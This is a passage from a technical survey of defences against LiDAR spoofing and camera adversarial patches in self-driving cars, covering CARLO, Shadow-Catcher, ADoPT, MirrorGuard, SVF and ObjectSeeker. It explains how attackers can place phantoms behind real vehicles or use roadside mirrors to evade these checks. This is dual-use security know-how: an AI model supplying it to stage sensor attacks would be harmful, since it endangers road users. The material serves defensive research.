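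The area is rarely completely empty, because boxes are inexact and stray reflections occur. Shadow-Catcher therefore gives each point a weight, which is highest just behind the middle of the object:

weight = 0.5^(depth / α) × 0.5^(offset / α)

Depth runs from 0 at the near end of the gap to 1 at the far end, and offset runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. The constant α sets how quickly the weight falls. Shadow-Catcher averages the weights, rescales the result to a score between 0 and 1, and flags any score above 0.2 as suspicious. With α set to 0.5 for illustration, a single point halfway along the gap and halfway out to the side scores exactly 0.2. Road points spread evenly over the whole area score about 0.25, so Shadow-Catcher would flag a phantom with no gap behind it.

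Because the score is an average, a single point in the wrong place can make a real object look suspicious, and an attacker could try to use this to make the car dismiss a real pedestrian. Shadow-Catcher therefore passes suspicious cases to a second model, which classifies them by how the points behind the object cluster. The area behind a phantom usually contains several dense clusters of road points, while the area behind a real object remains mostly empty even after an attacker adds a few points. The second model distinguished the two with 96% accuracy. In the group's analysis, an attacker would have needed at least 200 points to make the area behind a real object look like the area behind a phantom.

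Hau's group tested the system on 600 scans, each with a phantom car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. It detected 94% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects, often because a larger object stood behind them. The group's hand-checked scans contained about five objects each, so that error rate would produce roughly one false alarm every three scans, or more than three a second, before the second model corrects any.

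Checking a real object took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, and checking a phantom took 17 to 20. Hau's group called this more than twice as fast as CARLO, but they compared it with the 100 milliseconds that CARLO's slow test needs. CARLO averages 8.5 milliseconds with both tests, so neither system has a clear advantage in speed.

### What happened when other researchers rebuilt the checks

The results so far come from the people who designed the defences. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) had no source code for CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, so they rebuilt both for *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They also rebuilt SVF, a detector design by Sun's group that learns from the scene as viewed from the sensor's position. CARLO and SVF again greatly reduced the success of attacks that placed phantoms 5 to 8 metres ahead, which supports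 the original results under the original conditions.

CARLO offered little protection at longer range. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed phantoms 30 metres away, the attack succeeded almost as often with CARLO as without it. When the attack used 200 false points, CARLO distinguished phantoms from real cars about as well as random guessing.

Hau's point counts help explain why. Suppose 117 rays head towards a car-sized box at that distance, about the number of points an average car returns at 25 to 30 metres. Sixty false points would give a penetration ratio of 57 / 117, or 0.49, instead of the 0.97 in the earlier example. With 110 false points, the ratio would be 0.06, close to that of a real car.

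These phantoms can be harmful even at a distance, because one approaching from 40 metres away could make the car brake before the phantom is close enough for CARLO to reject it.

An attacker can also make CARLO miss real cars. False points placed behind a real car increase its penetration ratio, and CARLO may then reject the car as a phantom. In tests with 200 points scattered at random, this worked in more than 40% of cases when the real car was 50 metres away. A car at that distance returns only a few dozen points, so the false points easily outnumber the real ones. CARLO is meant to prevent needless braking, but it can cause a collision if the software deletes every box that fails the check.

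The most damaging result involved phantoms placed in line with a real vehicle. Hallyburton's group devised this placement mainly to get past systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, but it also defeats checks based on occlusion. If the phantom is behind the real car, the car blocks most of the rays that would have passed through the phantom's box. The few points that remain look like those of a partly hidden real car, which a detector should accept.

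In simulated attacks of this kind, the rebuilt CARLO let through all the phantoms that had fooled PointPillars, 99.9% of those that had fooled PointRCNN and 92.3% of those that had fooled PIXOR, another LiDAR-only detector. A version of PointPillars with SVF still missed 90.3% of the attacks. The phantoms were 5 to 16 metres behind the real vehicle, with 10 to 200 false points. The attacks' success rate hardly depended on the distance or the number of points.

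Shadow-Catcher performed worse than Hau's group had reported, even against the simpler attacks. Against phantoms behind real vehicles, it let through 91% of those that had fooled PointPillars, and it wrongly rejected 68% of the real objects. Hau's group had reported 6.9%. Hallyburton's group gave several reasons for the weaker results:

- Hau's group had used the hand-drawn boxes in KITTI's labels, while a real car has only the boxes from its detector. A small error in a box moves the area where Shadow-Catcher expects the gap, so the area may take in ordinary road.
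- They had chosen their settings using the same data on which they reported the results.
- They had tested only 200 scans, with three sets of false points.

The attack may also account for part of the difference, since it put false points into the gaps behind real cars. *You Can't See Me* (2022), a study of removal attacks, reports a result much closer to the original. Its shadow check matched 92.9% of the objects in unattacked KITTI data to a gap. Real objects seem to cast usable gaps, but these may be hard to find when the boxes are imperfect or an attacker has tampered with the data.

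The same study tested CARLO against attacks that erase a pedestrian or vehicle from the scan. CARLO stopped none of the attacks that removed the object completely, because there was no box to test. It also caused more real objects to go missing. CARLO is designed to treat objects with few points as suspect, and a real object that has lost most of its points can look much like a phantom.

### CARLO on a different sensor

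*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested CARLO on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-laser LiDAR, whereas KITTI's has 64 lasers. CARLO flagged 48.0% of the scans that contained a phantom car of up to 200 points, almost the same as the 47.2% of untouched scans it flagged. With sparser phantoms of up to 64 points, it flagged 54.4% of the attacked scans and 47.9% of the untouched ones.

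These rates are per scan, so they look worse than rates per box. If a scan contains ten boxes and CARLO has an independent 6.2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, 47% of scans will contain at least one false alarm. Even so, the rates for attacked and untouched scans differed by less than one percentage point, so the check provided almost no useful information about the denser phantoms.

Researchers introducing a new defence have less reason to tune an older one carefully, so this result may understate what CARLO could do on nuScenes. But two of Cho's co-authors, Cao and Mao, had helped create CARLO, so they are less likely to have simply misunderstood the method. Cho and colleagues blamed the result on the detector's boxes, which often fitted the objects poorly or contained no object at all. The sensor may also matter, because with half as many lasers, fewer rays cross each box and an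 attacker needs fewer points to fill it.

A carmaker that wants to use CARLO should therefore set new thresholds for each combination of LiDAR and detector, based on the detector's own boxes and on objects at every distance at which the car might brake. Good results on KITTI at 5 to 8 metres are weak evidence of how the check will perform on a different car.

ADoPT, a system from Cho's group, compares each new scan with the previous ten without using boxes. It estimates how groups of points have moved, predicts where they should be now, and looks for clusters in the new scan that match nothing in the prediction. A phantom can appear without the traces that a real car driving into view normally leaves in earlier scans.

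ADoPT caught between 95% and 98% of the denser phantoms, including pedestrians, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of untouched scans. It caught 85.4% of sparse phantoms and wrongly flagged 9.3% of untouched scans. These results use different settings for each kind of phantom, chosen because they performed best, but in a car the kind of phantom cannot be known in advance. At 10 scans a second, even the lower false alarm rate would produce about 1,600 false alarms an hour.

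The tests of ADoPT covered only phantoms that appeared in a single scan. A phantom that lasts longer could become part of the history that ADoPT uses for comparison, unless the software removes it as soon as it appears. ADoPT is also currently too slow for a moving car, taking 2.1 seconds per scan, or 0.7 seconds in a less accurate version.

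## Removing false points before detection

A check on the detector's boxes can reject a phantom car, but the false points stay in the point cloud, where other parts of the software still use them. A filter that deletes the points before detection protects all the later components.

### Why the car may stop for something it hasn't recognised

Many driving systems keep an occupancy grid, a map that divides the car's surroundings into cells and marks each one as occupied or free. The grid doesn't record what kind of object fills a cell. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in Autoware, an open-source driving system whose planner stops the car for any obstacle in its path, recognised or not.

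Researchers replayed recordings of a phantom created by a roadside mirror. CenterPoint, one of Autoware's detectors, labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of the 216 scans containing it. Yet in the three recordings with the largest mirror, the phantom's points formed an obstacle close enough to the self-driving car's path to risk a stop in 41 of 85 scans. In at least 28 of those 41 scans, CenterPoint did not label the phantom a car, so a check on its car boxes could not have caught the phantom.

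In simulated drives, as the self-driving car approached the phantom car, less of the phantom remained in view, CenterPoint's confidence fell, and the tracker dropped it. But each scan still contained between 104 and 278 phantom points, enough to make the self-driving car stop.

Deleting points requires stronger evidence than raising an alarm, because no later component can recover deleted points. By contrast, if a box check wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the pedestrian's points still occupy cells in the grid, and the planner may stop for them.

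### Comparing each scan with earlier ones

One kind of evidence is an object's history, because an injected phantom can appear close to the car without having been in earlier scans.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a check called 3D-TC2. A neural network uses the previous 20 scans to predict what should fill each cell of an overhead grid in the current scan, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian or background. The detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in the current scan. 3D-TC2 lays each box over the grid and finds the most common prediction among the cells it covers. If the detector reported a car where the network mostly predicted background, 3D-TC2 flags the box.

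You et al. tested 3D-TC2 by adding phantoms of up to 200 points to 362 nuScenes scans, about 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car. It caught more than 98% of the phantom cars that had fooled the detector, but only 57% of such phantom pedestrians when the detector was PointPillars and 47% when it was SECOND. A pedestrian's box is larger than the pedestrian, so even real pedestrians matched the prediction in only 53% to 58% of their cells.

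With PointPillars, 3D-TC2 also caught 95% of phantom cyclists, but it would probably flag most real cyclists too, because its prediction matched them in fewer than 10% of their cells.

3D-TC2 is fast, taking about 24 milliseconds per scan with PointPillars, including detection. The comparison takes only 5 of those milliseconds. But 3D-TC2 needs the detector's bounding boxes, so it can't protect the occupancy grid from points that the detector ignores.

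ADoPT, the method from Cho and colleagues that compares scans without using boxes, works on the points directly:

1. It estimates how far and in which direction each point has moved between two successive scans. A small neural network represents this motion, and ADoPT fits the network afresh to each pair of scans, so it needs no training data.
2. It moves the points from the last ten scans to where they should be now and merges them into one dense predicted scan.
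3. It overlays the new scan on the prediction and groups nearby points into clusters. If a cluster contains any predicted points, ADoPT discards it, because something was already there.
4. It calculates a score from the remaining clusters, which consist only of new points, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

False points can spoil the first step. The usual way to fit the motion is to minimise the Chamfer distance, which adds up the squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan. A phantom has no counterpart in the earlier scan, so this fit tends to drag genuine points towards it. ADoPT therefore minimises

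loss = Chamfer distance + 2 × coherence penalty

The coherence penalty grows when points in the same cluster move differently. This keeps each object's points together, so a few false points can't easily pull part of a real car out of place.

The score averaged 4.3 on untouched scans and 35.3 on attacked ones, and Cho and colleagues set the threshold at 15. Chamfer distance would have been poor at telling the two apart, since it averaged 0.11 on untouched scans and 0.13 on attacked ones.

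ADoPT flagged more than 85% of attacked scans and fewer than 10% of untouched ones. In the same comparison, 3D-TC2 flagged 16% to 21% of untouched scans. ADoPT's advantage was largest for phantom pedestrians.

But a real object, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van, may also have almost no history in earlier scans. These moments are rare, so error rates averaged over ordinary scans don't show how often ADoPT would flag such a child. Until someone measures this, using ADoPT to raise an alarm is safer than using it to delete points.

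ADoPT also tends to miss phantoms that touch a real object, because the two form a single cluster. Cho and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. Their argument is less convincing if the phantom makes a parked car appear to stick out into the lane.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT needs 2.1 seconds to process one scan, and a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres in that time. It takes this long even though it estimates the motion only once for each new scan and applies the result to the older ones. The faster version merges nearby points but keeps only about 87% of the original accuracy.

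### Finding a car that other objects have hidden

Extra points can also hide a real car. Placing certain objects on or around a parked car may stop the detector from recognising it. The car's own points usually remain in the scan, so software can still find it. This makes the attack easier to counter than removal attacks, in which those points are missing.

In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter that looks for the hidden car and removes points that don't belong to it. They modelled the car because the added objects can have almost any shape, while ordinary cars look fairly similar.

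The filter removes the road surface from the scan, groups the remaining points ahead of the vehicle and picks the cluster that looks most like a car. If the detector has reported no vehicle there, the filter treats the cluster as suspicious. A neural network then estimates where the hidden car's surface lies. It outputs 128 surface points for a sparse cluster and 512 for a dense one, because the 512-point version tends to produce false surface when the cluster has few points.

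The filter deletes every point in the cluster whose squared distance from the estimated surface exceeds 0.08, which corresponds to a distance of about 28 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres. The detector can then process the cleaned scan, so in effect it runs on a suspicious scene twice, once before filtering and once after.

Zhang and colleagues tested four published attacks on KITTI scans, with the hidden car 10 to 50 metres away. The detector found 11% to 26% of the cars without the defence and 88% to 95% with it. Each rate comes from only 60 scans, so one extra miss lowers it by 1.7 percentage points, and the small differences between attacks and distances mean little.

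The filter also worked reasonably well against attacks missing from its training data, finding 87% to 92% of the cars. When the group trained it only on random clusters of extra points, the rate fell to as low as 72% at 40 to 50 metres. In road tests with a real 32-laser sensor, it found 87% to 93% of hidden sedans but only 80% of hidden vans, even after the group added van data to the training set.

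Processing took about 55 milliseconds per scan on a workstation, including the PIXOR detector. An earlier defence from some of the same researchers took 2 to 3 seconds. On Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer closer to what a vehicle might carry, the new filter took 90 milliseconds with PointPillars and 120 with PIXOR. The 120-millisecond time is too slow for a LiDAR that produces ten scans a second, unless the computer can work on several scans at once, though the group describes both times as real-time. The group also reports an average of 442 milliseconds for one road test with a passing vehicle. This may be a misprint, since the other road tests took between 44 and 51.

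A false alarm from the filter creates a phantom car. In simulated streets, the system reported phantom cars in 2.1% of scans near a bus shelter, 1.3% near a billboard, 1.1% near a traffic barricade and none near a traffic drum. The filter may not have caused all of these errors, since perception can also make them without it.

None of the attacks in these tests targeted the filter itself. An adaptive attacker would try to make the added objects look like part of the car's surface, and the published detection rates don't show how well the filter would work against such an attack.

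### Why mirrors get past the other checks

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) created phantoms without electronics. They placed flat mirrors beside the road, which reflected the LiDAR's own beams onto a real object and back. In tests with a real vehicle running Autoware, the software treated the resulting points as genuine, and the car made false emergency stops.

A LiDAR assumes that its light travels in a straight line. When a mirror bends the path, the sensor measures the total length but places the point along the beam's original direction:

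apparent distance = sensor to mirror + mirror to object

If the mirror is 8 metres away and reflects the beam onto a parked car 5 metres from the mirror, a copy of the parked car appears 13 metres away, behind the mirror. A copy of the approaching car can also appear behind the mirror.

Each point in a mirror phantom comes from the sensor's own pulse and a correctly measured travel time, so pulse fingerprinting and checks for injected light both accept it. The phantom also changes from scan to scan much as a real object would. Bouferroum and colleagues applied the main tests from CARLO (with close-fitting boxes) and ADoPT to 191 recorded mirror phantoms, and neither flagged any. Shadow-Catcher's shadow test flagged 68% of the phantoms at one setting, but it also flagged every comparable real vehicle in simulation. The group reconstructed these tests from the published descriptions, so the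 exact figures are less certain than the finding that the tests generally fail.

### How MirrorGuard recognises a reflection

MirrorGuard uses three physical facts about reflected beams.

The beam must cross the board that carries the mirror. For each point, MirrorGuard calculates

λ = distance along the beam to the board's plane / distance to the point

A value between 0 and 1 means the board's plane lies between the sensor and the point. In the example above, λ is 8 / 13, or 0.62. MirrorGuard also checks that the beam crosses this plane within the edges of the board.

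Light can't pass through the opaque board, so a point that appears behind it along a beam that hits the board must be a reflection. MirrorGuard has to estimate the board's position and edges from the scan, and those estimates can be wrong.

The light also hits the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, and loses power each time:

power with mirror = reflectance² × power without mirror

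A mirror that reflects 60% of the light would leave 36% of the power after two reflections. The recorded phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. Darkness alone would be a poor test, because asphalt and shadows can appear just as dark in LiDAR data. MirrorGuard therefore applies the darkness test only to points that appear behind a suspected board.

To find these boards, MirrorGuard looks for flat, nearly vertical surfaces 2 to 18 metres away. A candidate for the main test must return at least 80 points and be at least three times as bright as its surroundings. MirrorGuard then groups the points that appear behind the board and follows each group from scan to scan. It normally needs four observations to confirm a phantom, and it requires stronger evidence for brighter groups. A separate test can confirm some small groups after two observations.

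After MirrorGuard confirms a phantom, it deletes the group, adds neighbouring dark points and keeps tracking the phantom through brief gaps in the evidence.

MirrorGuard needs no training. It sets two thresholds from the first 60 scans of a single drive, without labels, and keeps its other settings fixed. Its only inputs are direction, distance and calibrated brightness from the LiDAR, and the car's own position.

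Bouferroum and colleagues disabled parts of MirrorGuard and found that each cue mattered. With the board-crossing test alone, only 58% of the points that MirrorGuard deleted from the real recordings belonged to a reflection. Adding the opacity test raised this to 91%, and the full system reached 98%. Removing the darkness test from the full system reduced the share of phantom points it caught from 96% to 89%.

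### How well it worked

The main test used nine recordings of the mirror attack, covering three board angles and three mirror sizes. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points and wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. Of all the points it deleted, 98.30% were reflections. It began deleting points in the first scan with labelled phantom points or in the next one.

With the filter, CenterPoint no longer reported a phantom car in any scan, and the number of scans with a risk of stopping fell from 41 to 1. CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected without it.

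In simulated drives with Autoware in control, the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 attacked runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. The unprotected car stopped for less than 2 seconds each time, which was still dangerous. In another five attacked runs with a second car following, the second car hit the unprotected car every time, but no such crashes happened with MirrorGuard.

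MirrorGuard took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on eight threads of a server processor, without a graphics chip, and finished 98.9% of scans within 100 milliseconds. On one thread, the average rose to 93 milliseconds before the final release step, so a car with little spare processor capacity might struggle to keep up.

Bouferroum and colleagues also trained five published machine-learning models to find the phantom points. The best of them, LMNet, caught slightly more than MirrorGuard (98.4%) when its training data included the same site and board angles. Its detection rate fell to 50% at angles outside its training range, and to 3% on real phantom points when it had trained only on simulated data. Physical rules have a clear advantage here because a carmaker can't collect examples of every mirror.

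The evidence from real roads is still limited. All nine attack recordings come from one closed campus, with the car moving at about 8 km/h. Three of MirrorGuard's five authors had worked on the original attack, and no independent group has yet repeated the tests. In ordinary city traffic, MirrorGuard deleted nothing in the car's path across 459 scans, or about 46 seconds of driving at ten scans a second. That is far too short to show how often it would delete a real object in a year of driving.

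### Where MirrorGuard stops working

Four conditions define the attacks that MirrorGuard covers:

- The board must be large enough for the LiDAR to recognise it as a flat surface.
- It must look bright against its surroundings.
- The phantom must lie within a limited depth behind it, which the software sets at 19 metres.
- The phantom must stay in view over several scans.

At higher speeds, the phantom appears in fewer scans, and MirrorGuard can miss it. In simulations at 30 km/h, the phantom appeared in four or five scans, and MirrorGuard removed at least 99.7% of its points. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two board angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans. Autoware's tracker hardly registered the phantom in those two drives either, but a system that reacts to a single scan might still brake.

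An adaptive attacker could try to get past the darkness test with a brighter phantom. In tests at about twice the recorded brightness, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of the phantom's points from the real recordings and 82% in simulation. In ten simulated drives with Autoware, the car never stopped. An operator worried about brighter phantoms can turn the darkness test off. MirrorGuard then removes about 89% of the phantom's points in the real recordings and 80% in simulation, over a wide range of brightness.

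An attacker might also try to make MirrorGuard delete a real object by placing the phantom beside it. In simulation, it deleted at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. To test a board that is harder to see, the group deleted three quarters of the board's own points from the recordings, and MirrorGuard still removed 89% of the phantom.

These results are reassuring, but the group changed the brightness and visibility in software instead of building new mirrors and testing them on a road. An attacker who knows the four conditions also has a reason to break one of them, and he controls the board and where it stands. The results suggest that MirrorGuard stops the known attack and tolerates moderate changes to it.

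MirrorGuard isn't designed to handle attacks that hide objects, although Yahia and colleagues showed that a mirror can hide objects as well as add them. It also isn't designed to handle curved or moving mirrors, or light that bounces off more than one mirror. The tests didn't cover rain, fog or changes in daylight. Glass buildings and wet roads create reflections without an attacker, and how MirrorGuard handles them is still an open question.

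### What it costs to wait for confirmation

A filter can reduce false alarms by waiting for more scans, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. MirrorGuard therefore delays only the points in directions it flags as possibly containing a board. In the simulated drives, these points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, and all the others after 0.13 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 10 metres in 0.73 seconds and less than 2 metres in 0.13.

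The held points averaged 4.9% of each scan in the real recordings, but they can include points from a pedestrian. If someone steps out beside a suspected board, the detection of that person could reach the planner more than half a second late, even if MirrorGuard deletes none of their points. The simulated drives measured whether the car stopped for phantoms, but not how quickly it reacted to a real person in those directions.

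Without the extra wait, MirrorGuard would have removed 94.92% of the phantom's points from the recordings instead of 96.31%. A carmaker might reasonably accept that drop of 1.4 percentage points so that its cars see pedestrians sooner, provided the remaining phantom points don't make the cars brake.

MirrorGuard can wait for confirmation because a reflection remains physically impossible as a direct return, however long it lasts. ADoPT can't wait, because a phantom left in the data becomes part of the history it relies on. It has to decide immediately, so its slow processing is a particular problem.

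### Choosing a filter

| Defence | Data needed | Time per scan | Threat covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 | The current scan, 20 earlier scans and the detector's boxes | 24 ms, including PointPillars | Phantom cars that appear suddenly; weak on pedestrians |
| ADoPT | The current scan and 10 earlier ones | 2.1 s, or 0.7 s with lower accuracy | Phantoms of any type that appear suddenly |
| Filter by Zhang and colleagues | The current scan and the detector's boxes | About 55 ms on a workstation and 90–120 ms on a Jetson, including the detector | Vehicles hidden by nearby objects |
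| MirrorGuard | Several scans with calibrated brightness, and the car's position | 59 ms of processing; suspicious points arrive after 0.73 s | Phantoms from a fixed, flat mirror |

The times were measured on different computers, so they are a better guide to whether a method is practical than to which one is fastest. All the methods except ADoPT are fast enough to consider, but each has a large gap in its coverage. MirrorGuard works by finding a board, so it would normally not remove a laser phantom, and 3D-TC2 may fail to remove a mirror phantom that has been in view for a while.

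A fleet operator who wants to defend against more than one threat would have to combine filters, and their order could matter. Zhang's filter looks for car-shaped clusters that the detector has missed. A mirror phantom is often such a cluster, so the filter could clean it up and help the detector report it as a car. MirrorGuard should therefore run first, though nobody has published a test of the two together.

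## Building detectors that are harder to fool

Filters and box checks do not change the detector, so it still detects 60 false points as a car when those defences miss a phantom. The alternative is to retrain or redesign the detector.

### What the sensor's own view preserves

Most leading LiDAR detectors work from an overhead grid or from 3D coordinates, and both make it hard for a neural network to detect occlusion. Suppose a van 10 metres away hides half of a car 30 metres away. On an overhead grid with 20-centimetre cells, the two vehicles are about 100 cells apart, but a single convolutional layer spans only a few cells.

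Sun and colleagues recommend the front view, a picture of the scene from the sensor's own position. The direction of each laser ray determines the pixel:

column = horizontal angle / horizontal angle between rays

row = vertical angle / vertical angle between rays

The software divides each angle by the spacing between rays and rounds down to get the point's column and row. If the rays are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a point 10 degrees to the side and 2 degrees up lands in column 50 and row 5. The point's distance doesn't affect which pixel it lands in, so the software can store the distance as that pixel's value, much as a photograph stores brightness.

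In this picture, the edge of the van lies right beside the visible half of the car, so a network can relate the two. If an attacker imitates the same half-hidden car 6 metres ahead with nothing in front of it, the neighbouring pixels show road and buildings further away. The fake is also visibly sparser than a real car, which fills nearly the whole area. When 2,000 rays head towards a spot and the attacker controls 60 of them, only 3% of the pixels there show the false distance, scattered among background pixels.

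The front view has its own drawbacks. A car at 30 metres appears only about a third as wide as it does at 10 metres, and objects at different distances overlap. Largely for these reasons, LaserNet, a detector that uses only the front view, is less accurate than the leading designs.

### Why adding a second view didn't help

The obvious remedy is to give the detector both the overhead view and the front view. Two designs, MV3D and MVF, already did this to improve accuracy. MV3D runs a separate network on each view, then combines their features, which are the numbers each network computes to describe the scene. MVF groups the points once into 3D cells and once into narrow wedges that spread out from the sensor, then combines the features from both groupings.

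Sun and colleagues rebuilt the two designs on top of PointPillars, without the camera images that MV3D normally also uses. Both versions were slightly more accurate than PointPillars on cars that were moderately hard to detect, but phantoms fooled them just as often.

To find out why, the group set the front-view features to zero. Average precision fell only a little. The detectors had learned to rely on the overhead or 3D features, which are enough to score well on ordinary roads, and made little use of the evidence of occlusion in their input.

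A carmaker buying a detector should therefore not take a front-view input as a sign of security. The carmaker can quickly check whether the detector uses the features from one view by setting them to zero, but a large drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that the detector resists attacks.

### How sequential view fusion works

In sequential view fusion (SVF), the design that Sun's group proposed instead, a network has to interpret the front view before the detector runs:

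1. The software projects the point cloud into the front view.
2. A segmentation network, which classifies individual pixels instead of drawing boxes, gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1. The score is the estimated probability that the pixel belongs to a vehicle.
3. The software finds the pixel for each 3D point and attaches its score to the point. A point that consisted of three coordinates and an intensity now has a fifth number.
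4. A 3D detector such as PointPillars or PointRCNN draws boxes using the points and their scores.

In the front view, scoring pixels is easier than drawing boxes because the network doesn't have to estimate an object's full size or position. The segmentation network also has its own training target, so it must learn to recognise vehicles from the front view even if the 3D detector could have performed well without that information. Setting the pixel scores to zero reduced accuracy more than the same test had on MV3D and MVF.

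SVF reduced the mean attack success rate from about 80% to 2.3%, compared with 5.5% for CARLO. In 1,000 attempts, that is 23 successful phantoms instead of 55. The table compares versions of PointPillars on KITTI:

| Version | Average precision, easy cars | Moderate | Hard | Attack success with 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.56% | 76.87% | 72.09% | Over 95% |
| With MV3D's two views | 85.67% | 77.12% | 71.65% | About the same |
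| With MVF's two views | 86.77% | 79.15% | 75.72% | About the same |
| With CARLO added | 86.57% | 78.60% | 73.55% | Under 9.5% |
| With SVF | 85.93% | 74.12% | 70.19% | Under 4.5% |

SVF gives the best protection in the table but the lowest accuracy on moderate and hard cars. PointRCNN's accuracy drops similarly, from 78.58% to 76.56% on moderate cars and from 77.64% to 74.81% on hard ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to the two stages of training. The segmentation network scores its training scans differently from new scans, so the detector learns from scores that differ from those it later receives.

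The group expects better training to recover the loss. It found that none of the additional errors involved a vehicle close in front, and concluded that these errors wouldn't affect driving. A carmaker should check this on its own data, because average precision doesn't show whether a missed car was 20 metres away or 60.

An adaptive attacker has to fool both the segmentation network and the 3D detector. The segmentation network gave real vehicles an average score of about 0.73. Phantoms designed to fool Apollo averaged less than 0.08, and phantoms designed to raise the score never reached 0.2. However, as in CARLO's tests, the simulated attacker could only move the false points as a group, and an attacker who can place each point separately has more options.

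SVF also shares CARLO's main blind spot: in the tests by Hallyburton's group, it missed most phantoms placed behind real vehicles.

### Why training on attack examples achieved so little

Training a detector on examples of attacks doesn't require changing its design, but it gave only limited protection in tests by Sun and colleagues. They generated 100 phantoms of 60 points each and added two, chosen at random, to every scan in KITTI's training set, in places where nothing stood in front of them. They then retrained PointPillars and PointRCNN on these scans. The attack success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Average precision on hard cars, which include the most heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10 percentage points on both.

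The new examples conflict with the old ones. A cluster of 60 points is a real car if something hides the rest of the car and a phantom if nothing does, but the detector's features look much the same in both cases. The network can reduce its error most easily by reporting fewer sparse clusters, so it rejects a few more phantoms but also many partly hidden cars. Sun's group likewise attributes the small improvement to poorer detection of hidden cars.

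SVF did much better without any attacks in its training data, which suggests that the network's main problem was a lack of context. More examples wouldn't supply that context. Still, a hundred phantoms is a small collection, and a larger and more varied one might work better.

Adversarial training in the strict sense is a poor fit for LiDAR spoofing. It searches for the most harmful small change to each training example, which requires a limit on how far each input value may move. A spoofer is instead limited in how many points they can inject and where.

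The group also tested two image-recognition defences on Apollo, whose overhead grid resembles an image. Feature squeezing, which in this test meant smoothing the grid, did not remove the phantom. ME-Net, which reconstructs a cleaner version of the input, removed the phantom but made the detector miss real objects.

Choosing a different detector helps slightly but does not replace a defence. PointRCNN generally gave phantoms lower confidence than PointPillars did. Apollo was the easiest to fool with crude false points, perhaps because its grid discards so much detail. Carefully shaped phantoms still fooled all three detectors most of the time.

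### Patches that hide objects from a camera

Many cheaper cars have no LiDAR and rely on cameras to recognise objects far ahead. A camera image contains no measured distances, so software can't trace rays through it as CARLO does or apply SVF's method.

Much of the research on attacking camera detectors concerns adversarial patches. A patch is a pattern, such as a printed sticker or poster, that an attacker has optimised to make a model fail. In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss a pedestrian or vehicle that people can plainly see. The patch doesn't have to touch its target, because detectors also use information from elsewhere in the image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack that worked with a patch in the corner of the image, covering less than 0.5% of the pixels.

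Engineers can harden a camera detector by training it to recognise patches, adding a model that erases suspicious pixels, or limiting how much the detector relies on distant parts of the image. Xiang and colleagues note that published defences of these kinds offer no guarantee. Adaptive attackers have broken many comparable defences for image classifiers, which label a whole image instead of locating objects in it.

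A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed against a particular object in a particular image. Tsai and colleagues argue that adversarial training and certified defences are less practical for real-time driving because they often need a lot of computing power and cover only specific attacks. ObjectSeeker, the certified defence from Xiang's group, shows how much can be proved and how much computing the proof requires.

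### Why one masked copy must be clean

ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on many copies of an image, each with a different part blacked out. To make these copies, it uses k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines. For each line, it makes one copy with each side blacked out, giving 4k masked copies in total.

For each line, the software makes two copies of the image, one with each side blacked out. Unless the patch is big enough to touch every line, it lies entirely on one side of at least one of them, so at least one copy is free of it. The software doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position.

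In an image 1,240 pixels wide with 30 vertical lines spaced 40 pixels apart, a patch covering columns 610 to 670 touches only the line at 640. A copy of the image with everything to the right of column 600 blacked out contains none of the patch. A pedestrian in columns 300 to 360 is fully visible in that copy, so the detector can find them without interference from the patch.

If the patch is on the object, much less of the object remains visible. For a car in columns 560 to 720, that copy shows only the car's leftmost 40 columns. Another copy shows its rightmost 40, and horizontal lines may expose the roof or wheels. The detector has to recognise the car from one of these fragments.

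ObjectSeeker cannot determine which masked copies are clean, so it collects the boxes from all of them, and a single car may have dozens. It also runs the detector on the original image and discards a box from a masked copy if an original box of the same class covers more than 60% of it. It then groups similar remaining boxes and merges each group into one.

An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box in the original image, so that ObjectSeeker discards a correct box from a clean copy. But the false box would have to cover more than 60% of the correct one, and that limits how far it can be from the object:

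guaranteed coverage = (0.6 × area of the clean copy's box − area of that box outside the object) / area of the object

Suppose the object has an area of 100 units and the detector finds a box of 50 units in a clean copy, with 5 of them outside the object. The guaranteed coverage is (30 − 5) / 100, or 25%. Some box in the final output will cover more than 25% of the object, whatever the attacker does in the other copies. If 35 of the 50 units were outside the object, the result would be negative and there would be no guarantee.

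### What the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues measure the protection by testing every labelled object in a dataset against every position of a patch with a given size and shape. An object is certified only if it passes at every position. Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that are certified.

The proof allows for an attacker who knows the whole defence and can give the patch's pixels any values, including colours that no printer could reproduce. On KITTI, with a detector called YOLOR and one square patch covering 1% of the image, the group obtained these results:

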